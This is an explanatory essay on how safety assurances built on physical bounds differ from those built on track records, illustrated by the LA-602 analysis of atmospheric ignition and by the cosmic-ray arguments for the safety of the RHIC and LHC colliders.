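# Safety assurances from first-principles bounds and from operating experience

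## What separates an assurance based on a physical limit from one based on a track record?

A safety assurance is a claim, with reasons, that a technology will not cause a given harm. Engineers, manufacturers and regulators give such assurances for bridges, drugs, reactors and aircraft, and their reasons are roughly of two kinds. Some appeal to a physical limit: "this cannot happen, because the process loses energy faster than it releases it." Others appeal to a track record: "this has run for years without an accident." People often claim that assurances based on physical limits have held up more often. To test that claim against cases, we first need to know how the two arguments differ, and a good way to find out is to ask what would have to be false for each to fail.

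The energy argument fails if energy is not conserved, if the assumed rate of release or loss is wrong, or if a source of energy has been left out. A sceptic can test each of these possibilities. A record of accident-free years, by contrast, can be accurate even if an accident happens tomorrow. An assurance based on that record rests on the unstated assumptions that the coming years will resemble the past ones in whatever respect matters, and that the record is long enough for a rare fault to have appeared.

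Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912) gives the best-known illustration. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and in the end wrings its neck. The chicken's record of daily feedings was long and accurate, but it contained no information about why the man fed it, and that reason was the source of the danger.

### The basic terms

A first-principles bound is a limit on what can happen, derived from well-tested laws rather than the system's own history. For example, a marble released from the rim of a bowl cannot climb higher than the rim on the far side, no matter who made the bowl or how few people have tried it. A natural experiment is a natural process that has already produced the feared conditions, so observers can see the outcome. For example, a gardener who worries that frost will kill a shrub can check whether the same species grows wild on a colder hillside.

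An operating record is the history of a system's use or testing, including how often it failed, such as a lift's logbook. A fitted model is a formula with parameters chosen to match past data. A parent who marks a child's height on the door frame every birthday from four to ten, then draws a straight line through the marks, has made a fitted model. Its regime is the range of conditions in which the evidence was gathered, which here is the ages from four to ten but in other cases might be a range of sizes, energies or loads. Extrapolation means applying a record or a fitted model outside its regime. At six centimetres a year, extending the parent's line to age thirty gives a height of about two and a half metres. The prediction is wrong even though the parent measured and drew the line correctly, because growth stops in the teens and marks made before the age of ten could not have shown that.

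### Physical laws come from experience too

An obvious objection to this distinction is that people learned from observation that energy is conserved, so a first-principles bound looks like another track record.

Russell discussed this point using the sunrise. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow can reason that it always has, or can appeal to the laws of motion, under which a freely rotating body like the earth keeps rotating unless something outside interferes. But the only reason to trust the laws of motion is that they, too, have held so far. Russell concluded that there is more evidence for the laws, because the sunrise is just one of the countless cases they cover. He also concluded that the deeper doubt, whether the past is any guide to the future, applies equally to both arguments. That doubt therefore cannot be what separates them.

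The difference is one of degree, and one part of it is how widely people have tested the law. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), by the philosopher of science John Norton, reviews the evidence for the conservation of energy. In a popular lecture in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz worked through falling weights, water mills, springs, crossbows, steam engines, combustion, batteries and dynamos. In every case, capacity for work that disappeared in one form reappeared in another. James Joule had already measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat. Later in the century, the conservation of energy followed as a theorem from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and twentieth-century physics strengthened it further. A physicist can therefore dismiss a new perpetual motion machine without seeing it.

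An assurance based on a physical law also depends on whether the new case lies within the range over which the law has been tested. Chemists since Lavoisier have relied on the conservation of mass, and a chemist who weighs what goes into a flask and what comes out will never detect a violation. In a nuclear reaction, however, a measurable share of the mass leaves as energy. Einstein's E = mc² merged the conservation of mass and the conservation of energy into one law. Anyone who applied the chemists' version to nuclear reactions would have been extrapolating beyond the tests, however well established the law was.

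An assurance based on a physical limit also depends on the extra assumptions that connect the law to the case. Ruling out perpetual motion requires almost none, but showing that a particular reaction will die out requires assumptions about how fast it releases heat, how fast heat escapes, the shape and density of the material, and whether every process at work has been included. The perpetual motion argument is therefore much safer, even though both rest on the same law. An assurance can be at most as reliable as the law behind it, and it may be less reliable.

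The two kinds of assurance are therefore the ends of a spectrum, and most real ones lie somewhere between. The assurance that a lift cable will hold, for example, combines a load calculated from mechanics, a steel strength measured by pulling samples apart in a testing machine, and a wear rate taken from the maintenance records of other lifts. A natural experiment is also mixed. It provides a track record of a natural process, often over far longer times or in far harsher conditions than any test programme could manage, but applying that record to an artificial process requires an argument that the two match closely enough.

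### Why bismuth is not like wax

Track records differ enormously in how strongly they support a conclusion. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences with exactly the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples of wax do. Chemistry textbooks print melting points of elements based on a few measurements, but the inference about wax is fragile.

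Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts about the subject matter, rather than a universal rule, justify an inference from some cases to all. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, so a few samples can support a claim about all bismuth. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no comparable fact holds for them. Without such a fact, the inference is unjustified however many samples anyone collects. Even when there is such a fact, it can have exceptions. Sulphur is an element, but it comes in several forms with different melting points.

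A small sample can support a general claim when we already know which properties carry over from one case to the next. Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue, and carried out several thousand crystallisations, to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. She can have seen only a few crystals of pure radium chloride. As Norton recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), she and Ernest Rutherford nevertheless reported the form of those crystals as the form of the substance in general, and nobody objected. Crystallographers had spent the previous century finding out which properties all crystals of a substance share. From one perfectly cubic grain of table salt, a chemist can infer that other grains belong to the same crystal system, but not that they are also perfect cubes.

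Probability theory cannot do this job without facts about the particular case. Suppose that n samples all agree, and let q be the chance that a single sample would agree even if the generalisation were false. If the samples are independent, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds in favour of the generalisation by 1/qⁿ. Three samples improve the odds a millionfold if q is 0.01, but by a factor of less than 1.4 if q is 0.9. The result therefore depends heavily on q, which the theorem does not supply. Norton takes this as a reason to distrust the whole calculation. A Bayesian can answer that the facts about bismuth and wax determine q, which seems fair, but on either view the number of samples alone does not show how strong the evidence is. Likewise, accident-free years are strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous machine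 would probably have had an accident by now.

A long record without failure can suggest that future failure is less likely or more likely, depending on the subject. In *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* (2010), Norton discusses radioactive decay, in which an atom that has lasted a hundred units of time has the same chance of decaying in the next unit as it had in the first. A car tyre that has lasted a long time without bursting, however, is closer to bursting than a new one.

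The theory helps people judge an assurance by moving the risk of error from a general rule ("what has happened so far will go on happening") to a particular fact ("this substance is an element"). They can do little about a general rule except worry about how reliable it is, but they can investigate a fact. Norton describes this as the way science controls the risk in its inferences. In the limiting case, the fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion, so the only remaining risk is being wrong about the fact.

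### A serious criticism, and the reply

The fact that licenses the bismuth inference, that elements are uniform, is itself a generalisation. Someone must have learned it by examining samples of elements, and that inference needed a licensing fact of its own. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argues that this makes it impossible for induction to begin. Before anyone had learned anything by induction, people knew only what they had observed and what followed from it by deduction. If every induction requires prior knowledge of a licensing fact, and people learn such facts by induction, the first induction could never have taken place. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, similarly objects that Norton's local inferences must involve general principles if they are any good, and that the need to justify those principles brings back the old problem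 of induction. If the critics are right, a first-principles bound is no better justified than the records it depends on.

Norton replies that investigators do not have to know the licensing fact in advance. They can assume it provisionally, draw the inferences it would license, and find support for it later. Norton (2021), in *Large-Scale Structure*, a draft chapter of the later book, compares this to building a stone arch on a wooden frame, which the builder removes once the last stone is in place and the stones can hold one another up. Finding the support can take a long time. John Dalton knew early in the nineteenth century that eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. He needed the relative weights of the atoms to find the formula, and the formula to find the weights, so he guessed that the formula was HO. Chemists took about half a century to break the circle,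 with the help of hypotheses about gases and about heat that eventually supported each other and gained further support from physics. In other cases the support is never found. The steady-state cosmologists of the mid-twentieth century assumed that the universe looks the same at all times on the large scale. They never found independent evidence for the assumption, and the cosmic background radiation discovered in 1965 was strong evidence against it.

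This probably does not satisfy a determined sceptic, who will ask why a set of assumptions that support one another should be true. But Kelly thinks a theory of induction can be good without defeating the sceptic, and he grants that knowledge of a particular field makes a difference wherever people have it. That is enough for judging safety claims. Kelly also cites work by the philosopher Marc Lange on scientists who had good reason to expect the patterns they saw to continue, even with almost no theory to explain them. A track record alone can be evidence, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is until someone knows why the record came out as it did.

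### Four questions to put to any assurance

The discussion so far suggests four questions, which apply equally to a calculation from physics and to a logbook.

1. What does the assurance put a limit on? A bound on the energy of a reaction is not yet a bound on the harm, since a process that cannot run away may still poison people. "No accidents" depends in the same way on what the operator counted as an accident.

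2. What does the evidence cover? For a law, this means the range of conditions in which people have tested it. For a record or a fitted model it means the regime: how many hours, at what loads, in whose hands.

3. Which assumptions join the evidence to the claim? In the energy argument they are the rates and the list of processes. In the argument from accident-free years, the main one is that nothing important will change, and the person giving the assurance seldom states it.

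4. Has anyone checked those assumptions independently, by some route other than the argument that needs them? Here physical reasoning has a weakness of its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, point out that an argument for a very low risk can fail through a flaw in the theory, in the modelling or in the arithmetic. This is argument error: the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself flawed, apart from the risk it estimates. Suppose a calculation puts a disaster at one in a billion, and one calculation in a thousand of that kind contains a serious mistake. The billion then hardly matters, and the thing to find out is how likely the disaster would be if the calculation were wrong. A second team with a different method can bring the chance of a mistake down. For the assumption that the next ten years will be like the last ten, there is often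 no check available except the record itself.

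## How did physicists rule out that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer met with a small group of physicists in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists the group as Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber and four others. The group thought the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, might make light nuclei such as deuterium fuse and release more energy. Teller then asked whether the bomb could ignite the air, which is nearly four fifths nitrogen, since nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the nearby nitrogen react, and that heated the next layer of air enough to react too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

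Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secrecy, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations. In a 1991 interview, printed in the journalist Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later asked Konopinski at Los Alamos to study the problem more thoroughly. According to Bethe, Compton never saw either set of calculations.

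When the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, conclude that without such data physicists could not call ignition impossible, although Bethe's estimates put the bomb's temperature and pressure well below those needed for ignition. Teller made a similar point in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

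People now cite a calculation in the classified Los Alamos report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote thirteen months after Trinity. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but LA-602 cannot show exactly what anyone knew on the morning of the test.

### Energy gained and energy lost

A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy from burning faster than it loses energy to its surroundings. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared these two rates for air over a wide range of temperatures. When they did not know a value, they deliberately chose one that exaggerated the danger.

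The physicists most feared a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei collide and form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Most other outcomes of the collision release less, but they assumed 17.7 MeV for every reaction.

They also needed the cross section, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so in most low-energy collisions they bounce apart. They had no measurements of the cross section, so they used the geometrical area of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and assumed that every hit produced a reaction. In one version of the calculation, they ignored the repulsion and used this figure at all energies. In the other, they reduced it at low energies, using George Gamow's formula for the chance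 that a nucleus gets through the repulsion by quantum tunnelling.

Air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. At a temperature of 10 MeV (more than a hundred billion degrees), two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. Multiplying this density by the cross section and the speed gives 0.15 reactions per microsecond for each nucleus. Each reaction releases 17.7 MeV but uses up two nuclei, so the gain is 0.15 × 17.7 ÷ 2, or about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

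The hot region loses energy mainly through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"), which carry energy out of the hot region because air is transparent to them. Hotter electrons radiate more but take up energy from the nuclei more slowly. Physicists calculated the electron temperature at which these two rates balance, and from it the rate of energy loss.

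The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their description of it as disquieting, because it falls quickly as the temperature rises, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. It falls because hotter nuclei overcome their repulsion far more often, while radiation increases more slowly. Once nearly every collision counts as a reaction, the gain levels off because it can grow only as the nuclei move faster.

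Even with a safety factor of 1.6, the fire would go out. Each nucleus would gain 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1, for a net loss of 0.8 MeV. At this temperature a nucleus carries about 15 MeV of heat, and its electrons carry a comparable amount, so the air would cool substantially within some tens of microseconds. Cooling raises the safety factor, so the ratio of loss to gain would grow as the fire faded. For the gain to catch up with the loss at 10 MeV, the true cross section would have to be above 3.2 barns, and the paper already called 2 barns an extravagant assumption.

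### Could a bomb heat enough air?

No bomb could have heated enough air to 10 MeV. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so most alpha particles would escape a much smaller hot region, taking their energy with them. A sphere 57 metres in radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV they would average 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV in total. One kilogram of bomb material, roughly the amount fissioned in the Trinity bomb, yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV when completely fissioned. Heating the nuclei alone would therefore take the complete fission of about 1,200 tonnes, even if all the energy went into the air, and the authors thought at most one per cent would.

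If the nitrogen instead turns into carbon and oxygen, these heavier nuclei stop within about seven metres, so the sphere could be several hundred times smaller in volume. But this reaction releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium, so the loss exceeds the gain by a wider margin.

LA-602 also considers bombs large enough to heat the required volume. Radiation from a small hot region simply escapes, but in a large one the X-rays meet many hot electrons on the way out and take energy from them through a form of Compton scattering. LA-602 predicts that this additional loss would put out a nitrogen fire before it had spread more than a few hundred metres. The margin of 1.6 leaves out this loss, which would be important for bombs this large.

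The abstract of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last page allows that some less simple mode of burning might conceivably sustain itself. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, then recommends further work because of the complexity of its argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Physicists understood the energy losses well, but nobody had yet measured the rate of the nitrogen reaction.

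### Where "three in a million" comes from

The best-known number in this story, a probability of three in a million, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, not from LA-602. As Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her, the highest chance of vaporising the earth that Compton would accept was about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Buck's passage gives no calculation for the smaller figure, and it is hard to see how the reasoning in LA-602 could have produced one, because an energy balance yields a ratio of losses to gains, and a ratio of 1.6 does not translate into odds.

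People repeated the number anyway, sometimes incorrectly. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a reason for alarm. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Writers on AI have since named a proposed risk estimate, the "Compton constant", after Compton.

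Bethe's claim was about whether air can sustain a nitrogen fire under the conditions a bomb creates. If it cannot, repeating the test a million times would not produce three fires. But a person deciding whether to go ahead in July 1945 had to judge how sure to be, given the evidence, that the physicists were right, and a probability is a reasonable way to express that judgment.

Ord and colleagues' point about argument error connects the two. If the physicists' argument was sound, the chance of ignition was zero, so the remaining risk was the chance of a flaw in the argument multiplied by the chance of ignition given such a flaw. For illustration, someone in 1945 who put each of these chances at one in a thousand would have estimated the risk at one in a million, and could still have thought Bethe almost certainly right. Even if the argument was flawed, ignition should have been unlikely,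 because most mistakes in the calculation would have been too small to reverse its conclusion.

In 1942, the chance of a flaw in the physicists' reasoning was not obviously negligible. Bethe told Horgan that the same group then thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, and later found that it was very difficult. They had overestimated how readily a fuel would burn, and the same kind of error about the air would have been on the safe side. Still, the mistake shows that excellent physicists could misjudge a closely related problem.

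Bethe's public wording became firmer as the evidence about the atmosphere changed. Soon after the war, Time reported him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was writing that it was "impossible".

### Applying the four questions

LA-602 puts a limit on how far a nuclear fire can spread, but not on the damage a bomb can do. It warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a shock and radioactive contamination that were catastrophic on a world-wide scale. Someone who heard only that the atmosphere would not ignite might have missed this warning.

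Bethe (1946) addressed this question in the *Bulletin* for readers worried about the coming naval tests in the Pacific, one of which was to be under water. He estimated that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, a hundred thousand times lower than the 10 MeV at which the safety factor falls to 1.6. At such temperatures, nuclei collide with less energy than physicists routinely used in the laboratory. Bethe argued that extrapolating to higher energies calls for great caution, because new phenomena will certainly appear there, but that Gamow's theory had held in every test at low energies. His main worry was an unknown resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, the result fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

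Bethe found that even at 20 million degrees, roughly the temperature he gave for the centre of a star, the most probable reactions in water would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace the energy lost to radiation. He expected later bombs to be safe in this respect too, but wrote that each improved design would need its own detailed calculation before a test.

The energy balance assumes a complete list of reactions. Deliberately overestimating the cross section protects against an error in its value, but not against a reaction that nobody thought to include. Such an omission is why the Castle Bravo test of 1954 released far more energy than its designers expected. Besides collisions between nitrogen nuclei, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered hydrogen from steam thrown up over an ocean, and the protons, neutrons and alpha particles that a first round of reactions would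 send into unreacted nitrogen. Measured cross sections for the neutrons and alpha particles peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that the original analysis omitted a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Bomb tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The omission did not invalidate the argument, because this reaction releases little energy and uses up the neutron, but omitting a reaction can invalidate an argument of this kind.

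Independent checks of the assumptions made the case much stronger after 1946, but stars had already provided one. The elements that are abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, and Bethe reasoned that if they reacted readily at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have used them up or would shine more brightly. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

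Thermonuclear weapons were going to release hundreds of times more energy than the first bombs, so the US Atomic Energy Commission paid for a new cyclotron at Oak Ridge, which began operating in 1952. Alexander Zucker and others used it to make the missing measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know. Wiescher writes that Zucker's results confirmed Teller's estimates. In their joint article, Wiescher and Langanke add that the true probability of fusion is smaller than the geometrical value Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The assumed value was therefore a valid upper limit. A cross section half that size, for example, would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2.

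Weapons tests added a track record, with yields up to the roughly 50 megatons of the Soviet Tsar Bomba in 1961. That record alone covers only bombs and settings like those already tried, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements. Dudley's article led the US Department of Energy to ask for a reassessment. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, answered that extremely conservative calculations ruled out a chain reaction in air or sea, even for bombs of unrealistically high yield.

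In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They worked out what any planet's air or ocean would need to carry a nuclear detonation over an unlimited distance. They considered two kinds of detonation, one in which the gas is far hotter than the radiation passing through it, as in LA-602, and one in which the two have similar temperatures. This partly addressed the "less simple" modes of burning that had troubled the earlier authors. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation "under any circumstances".

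Physicists also calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one could burn, but only if something set it off with about 20 million megatons of energy, or 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba.

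## How do cosmic rays vouch for the safety of particle colliders?

Bethe and his colleagues could rule out a nitrogen fire because they knew which reactions to consider and roughly how much energy each would release. Particle colliders smash beams of protons or heavier nuclei together so that physicists can study what comes out, and some people have feared that this could include something unknown and dangerous. Physicists can't rule that out in the same way, because they can't work out an energy balance for a particle whose properties they don't know.

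Physicists have therefore relied largely on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are protons and heavier nuclei from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, they should have done so by now. The argument's great advantage is that it doesn't require knowing what the dangerous particle would be. But it holds only if there have been enough natural collisions, their products behave as a collider's would, and observers could notice any harm.

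An early version of this argument dates from 1979, when physicists at Berkeley were about to upgrade the Bevalac accelerator to fire nuclei as heavy as uranium. Two theorists had speculated that nuclear matter, if squeezed hard enough, might turn into a denser and more stable form. Some colleagues wondered whether a lump of it would sink into the Earth and consume the planet within seconds. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts that a committee dismissed the danger in a one-page report, partly on observational grounds. The laboratory director's office later searched for the report but found no record of it.

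In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered a worse possibility. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand and destroy everything it reached. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, summarises their answer that a collider is considerably less likely to start such a bubble than cosmic rays are to have started one already in the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us.

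### The Moon and the killer strangelet

Public concern began in 1999 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory had built on Long Island to collide gold nuclei. A reader of Scientific American asked whether it could make a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned another hypothetical product, the strangelet. After a wave of newspaper stories, Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger.

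Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks. For one to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable or very long-lived, it would have to have a negatively charged form, and RHIC would have to be able to make it. The strangelet would then have to survive being slowed by ordinary matter. After that it could attract positively charged nuclei and convert them into strange matter one after another. The panel had theoretical arguments against the first three conditions, and Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, reports that most physicists found them convincing.

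The panel also pointed to the Moon, where heavy nuclei have collided for billions of years because cosmic rays include many iron nuclei, the lunar surface contains iron, and there is no atmosphere to shield it. As Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) explain in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, this argument assumes that iron colliding with iron is similar enough to gold colliding with gold, and that a strangelet made at high speed would not break up as it ploughs into the lunar soil.

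At about the same time, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz avoided the assumption about speed by considering heavy cosmic rays that collide in interstellar space. Stars would eventually sweep up any strangelets produced there, and a star that turned into strange matter would explode, so the observed number of stellar explosions puts an upper limit on how often this happens. They assumed instead that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star.

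### Kent's arithmetic

Both groups used their arguments to set upper limits on the chance that ten years of running RHIC would destroy the Earth. Dar and his colleagues put the limit at 2 in 100 million for a rapid catastrophe. The first version of the Brookhaven review implied limits between 2 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions, and described even the weaker ones as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

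Kent multiplied these limits by the number of people alive, then about six billion. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths, and the most cautious limit in the panel's revised report, 1 in 100,000, means 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also argued that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certainty of killing the expected number.

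Kent also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. The world has about a billion times as many people, so a consistent rule would allow at most about a 10⁻¹⁵ yearly chance of killing everyone. Dar's limit is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher. Kent's ceiling fell to 10⁻²² when he also counted future generations.

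In a note added in 2015, Kent offered a guess at how four able physicists could have thought 1 in 10,000 comfortable. On the panel's cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of escaping them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, so its survival does show that RHIC is not certain to destroy the Earth. But if RHIC has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon has a chance of e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of surviving. Its survival therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size.

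After Kent complained, the panel refined its calculation, which tightened the limits tenfold, and removed the reassuring descriptions of them. In the revised report, the panel declined to say what limit would be acceptable and based the case for safety on theory. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised case. In April 2003, its website still directed readers to the original report.

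De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. It would be absurd as a forecast of deaths, but Kent did not present it as one. An upper limit is the largest risk consistent with the evidence, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. Kent objected to the claim that the natural experiment was enough by itself. For strangelets in 1999 it was not, and the safety case depended in large part on theoretical arguments.

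### Counting the natural collisions

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collides protons at much higher energies than RHIC. In a 2008 safety review for CERN, Ellis and colleagues estimated how many times cosmic rays had already produced such collisions.

When two protons of 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) collide head-on in the LHC, all 14 TeV can go into making new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the energy left for new particles grows only as the square root of the cosmic ray's energy. A cosmic-ray proton therefore needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, or 100,000 TeV, to match an LHC collision. Physicists have observed cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy.

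About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above this threshold strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive every second. Over 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, more than 3 × 10²² have arrived. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their working lives, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in total. Dividing 3 × 10²² by 2 × 10¹⁷ gives about 150,000, which Ellis and colleagues round to a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

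The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone about a billion such programmes. Our galaxy has some 10¹¹ stars and the visible universe has some 10¹¹ similar galaxies, which brings the total to about 10³¹ programmes.

These figures assume that the cosmic rays are protons. A nucleus with A protons and neutrons shares its energy among them, so it needs A times as much energy for each to match the LHC. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls as the square of that energy, which cuts the count by a factor of A². But each nucleus contains A particles, so the overall reduction is only a factor of A. If every high-energy cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, with A = 56, the Earth's total would still be about 1,800 programmes.

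The LHC also collides lead nuclei, which revived the question of strangelets. By then Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC. The particles produced there matched a simple model in which they emerge from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would hold together about as weakly as an ordinary nucleus, so it would be very unlikely to form in such heat. An ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons had only about a 10⁻¹³ chance of forming from the heat during the whole LHC programme, and a strangelet should be rarer still. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and found no sign that they behave differently from gold. This supported one of the assumptions behind the argument from the Moon.

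### Fast products and slow ones

The large number of cosmic-ray collisions is reassuring only if their products behave like those of collider collisions, but the products differ in speed. A cosmic ray hits something nearly at rest, so whatever it makes flies onward at almost the speed of light. In the LHC, the two beams carry equal and opposite momentum, so a new heavy particle could emerge slowly, and a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. This difference doesn't matter for a vacuum bubble, which would spread wherever it started, but it matters a great deal for a tiny black hole, which might pass through the Earth in a fraction of a second if fast or settle inside it if slow.

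*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reasons for dismissing the risk of black holes at colliders changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions in which gravity becomes strong at short distances. A 2003 CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to evaporate, to dismiss the risk. Most physicists accept Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 a respected theorist questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

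In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN, assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking was wrong and that tiny black holes last for ever. Such black holes would usually start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks, and ordinary electrical drag would stop the charged ones. The Earth could stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop those well above 100 TeV. Any made by cosmic rays would have been collecting in the Earth and the Sun for billions of years, with no visible effect.

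A neutral black hole is harder to stop, because it interacts with matter only through gravity. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate, but they could not strictly exclude one. They roughly estimated that a neutral black hole would have to pass through about 3 million kilometres of material as dense as the Earth, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, to slow down. The Sun could not stop it either. The hundred thousand programmes on the Earth and the billion on the Sun are therefore no evidence of safety for neutral black holes.

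### Eight white dwarfs

Giddings and Mangano repaired the argument by considering denser targets. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star that packs roughly the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth. The same rough estimate gives a stopping distance of about 1.5 kilometres in a white dwarf and less than a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star, which is denser still.

They then compared how quickly a trapped black hole would grow in the Earth and in a dense star, assuming the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. The result depends on the number of extra dimensions.

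| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most extreme case) | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | tens of thousands of years | comparably short (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years or more | up to 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 or more | about 100 billion years | up to about 10 million years (neutron star) |

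The Sun will last about another five billion years, so with three or more extra dimensions the Earth would be safe even with a black hole inside it. With one or two, the argument for safety depends on the white dwarfs. The LHC's own operating record is almost useless here, because even the fastest disaster in the table would take tens of thousands of years. We would expect a decade without incident whether or not a black hole was growing inside the Earth.

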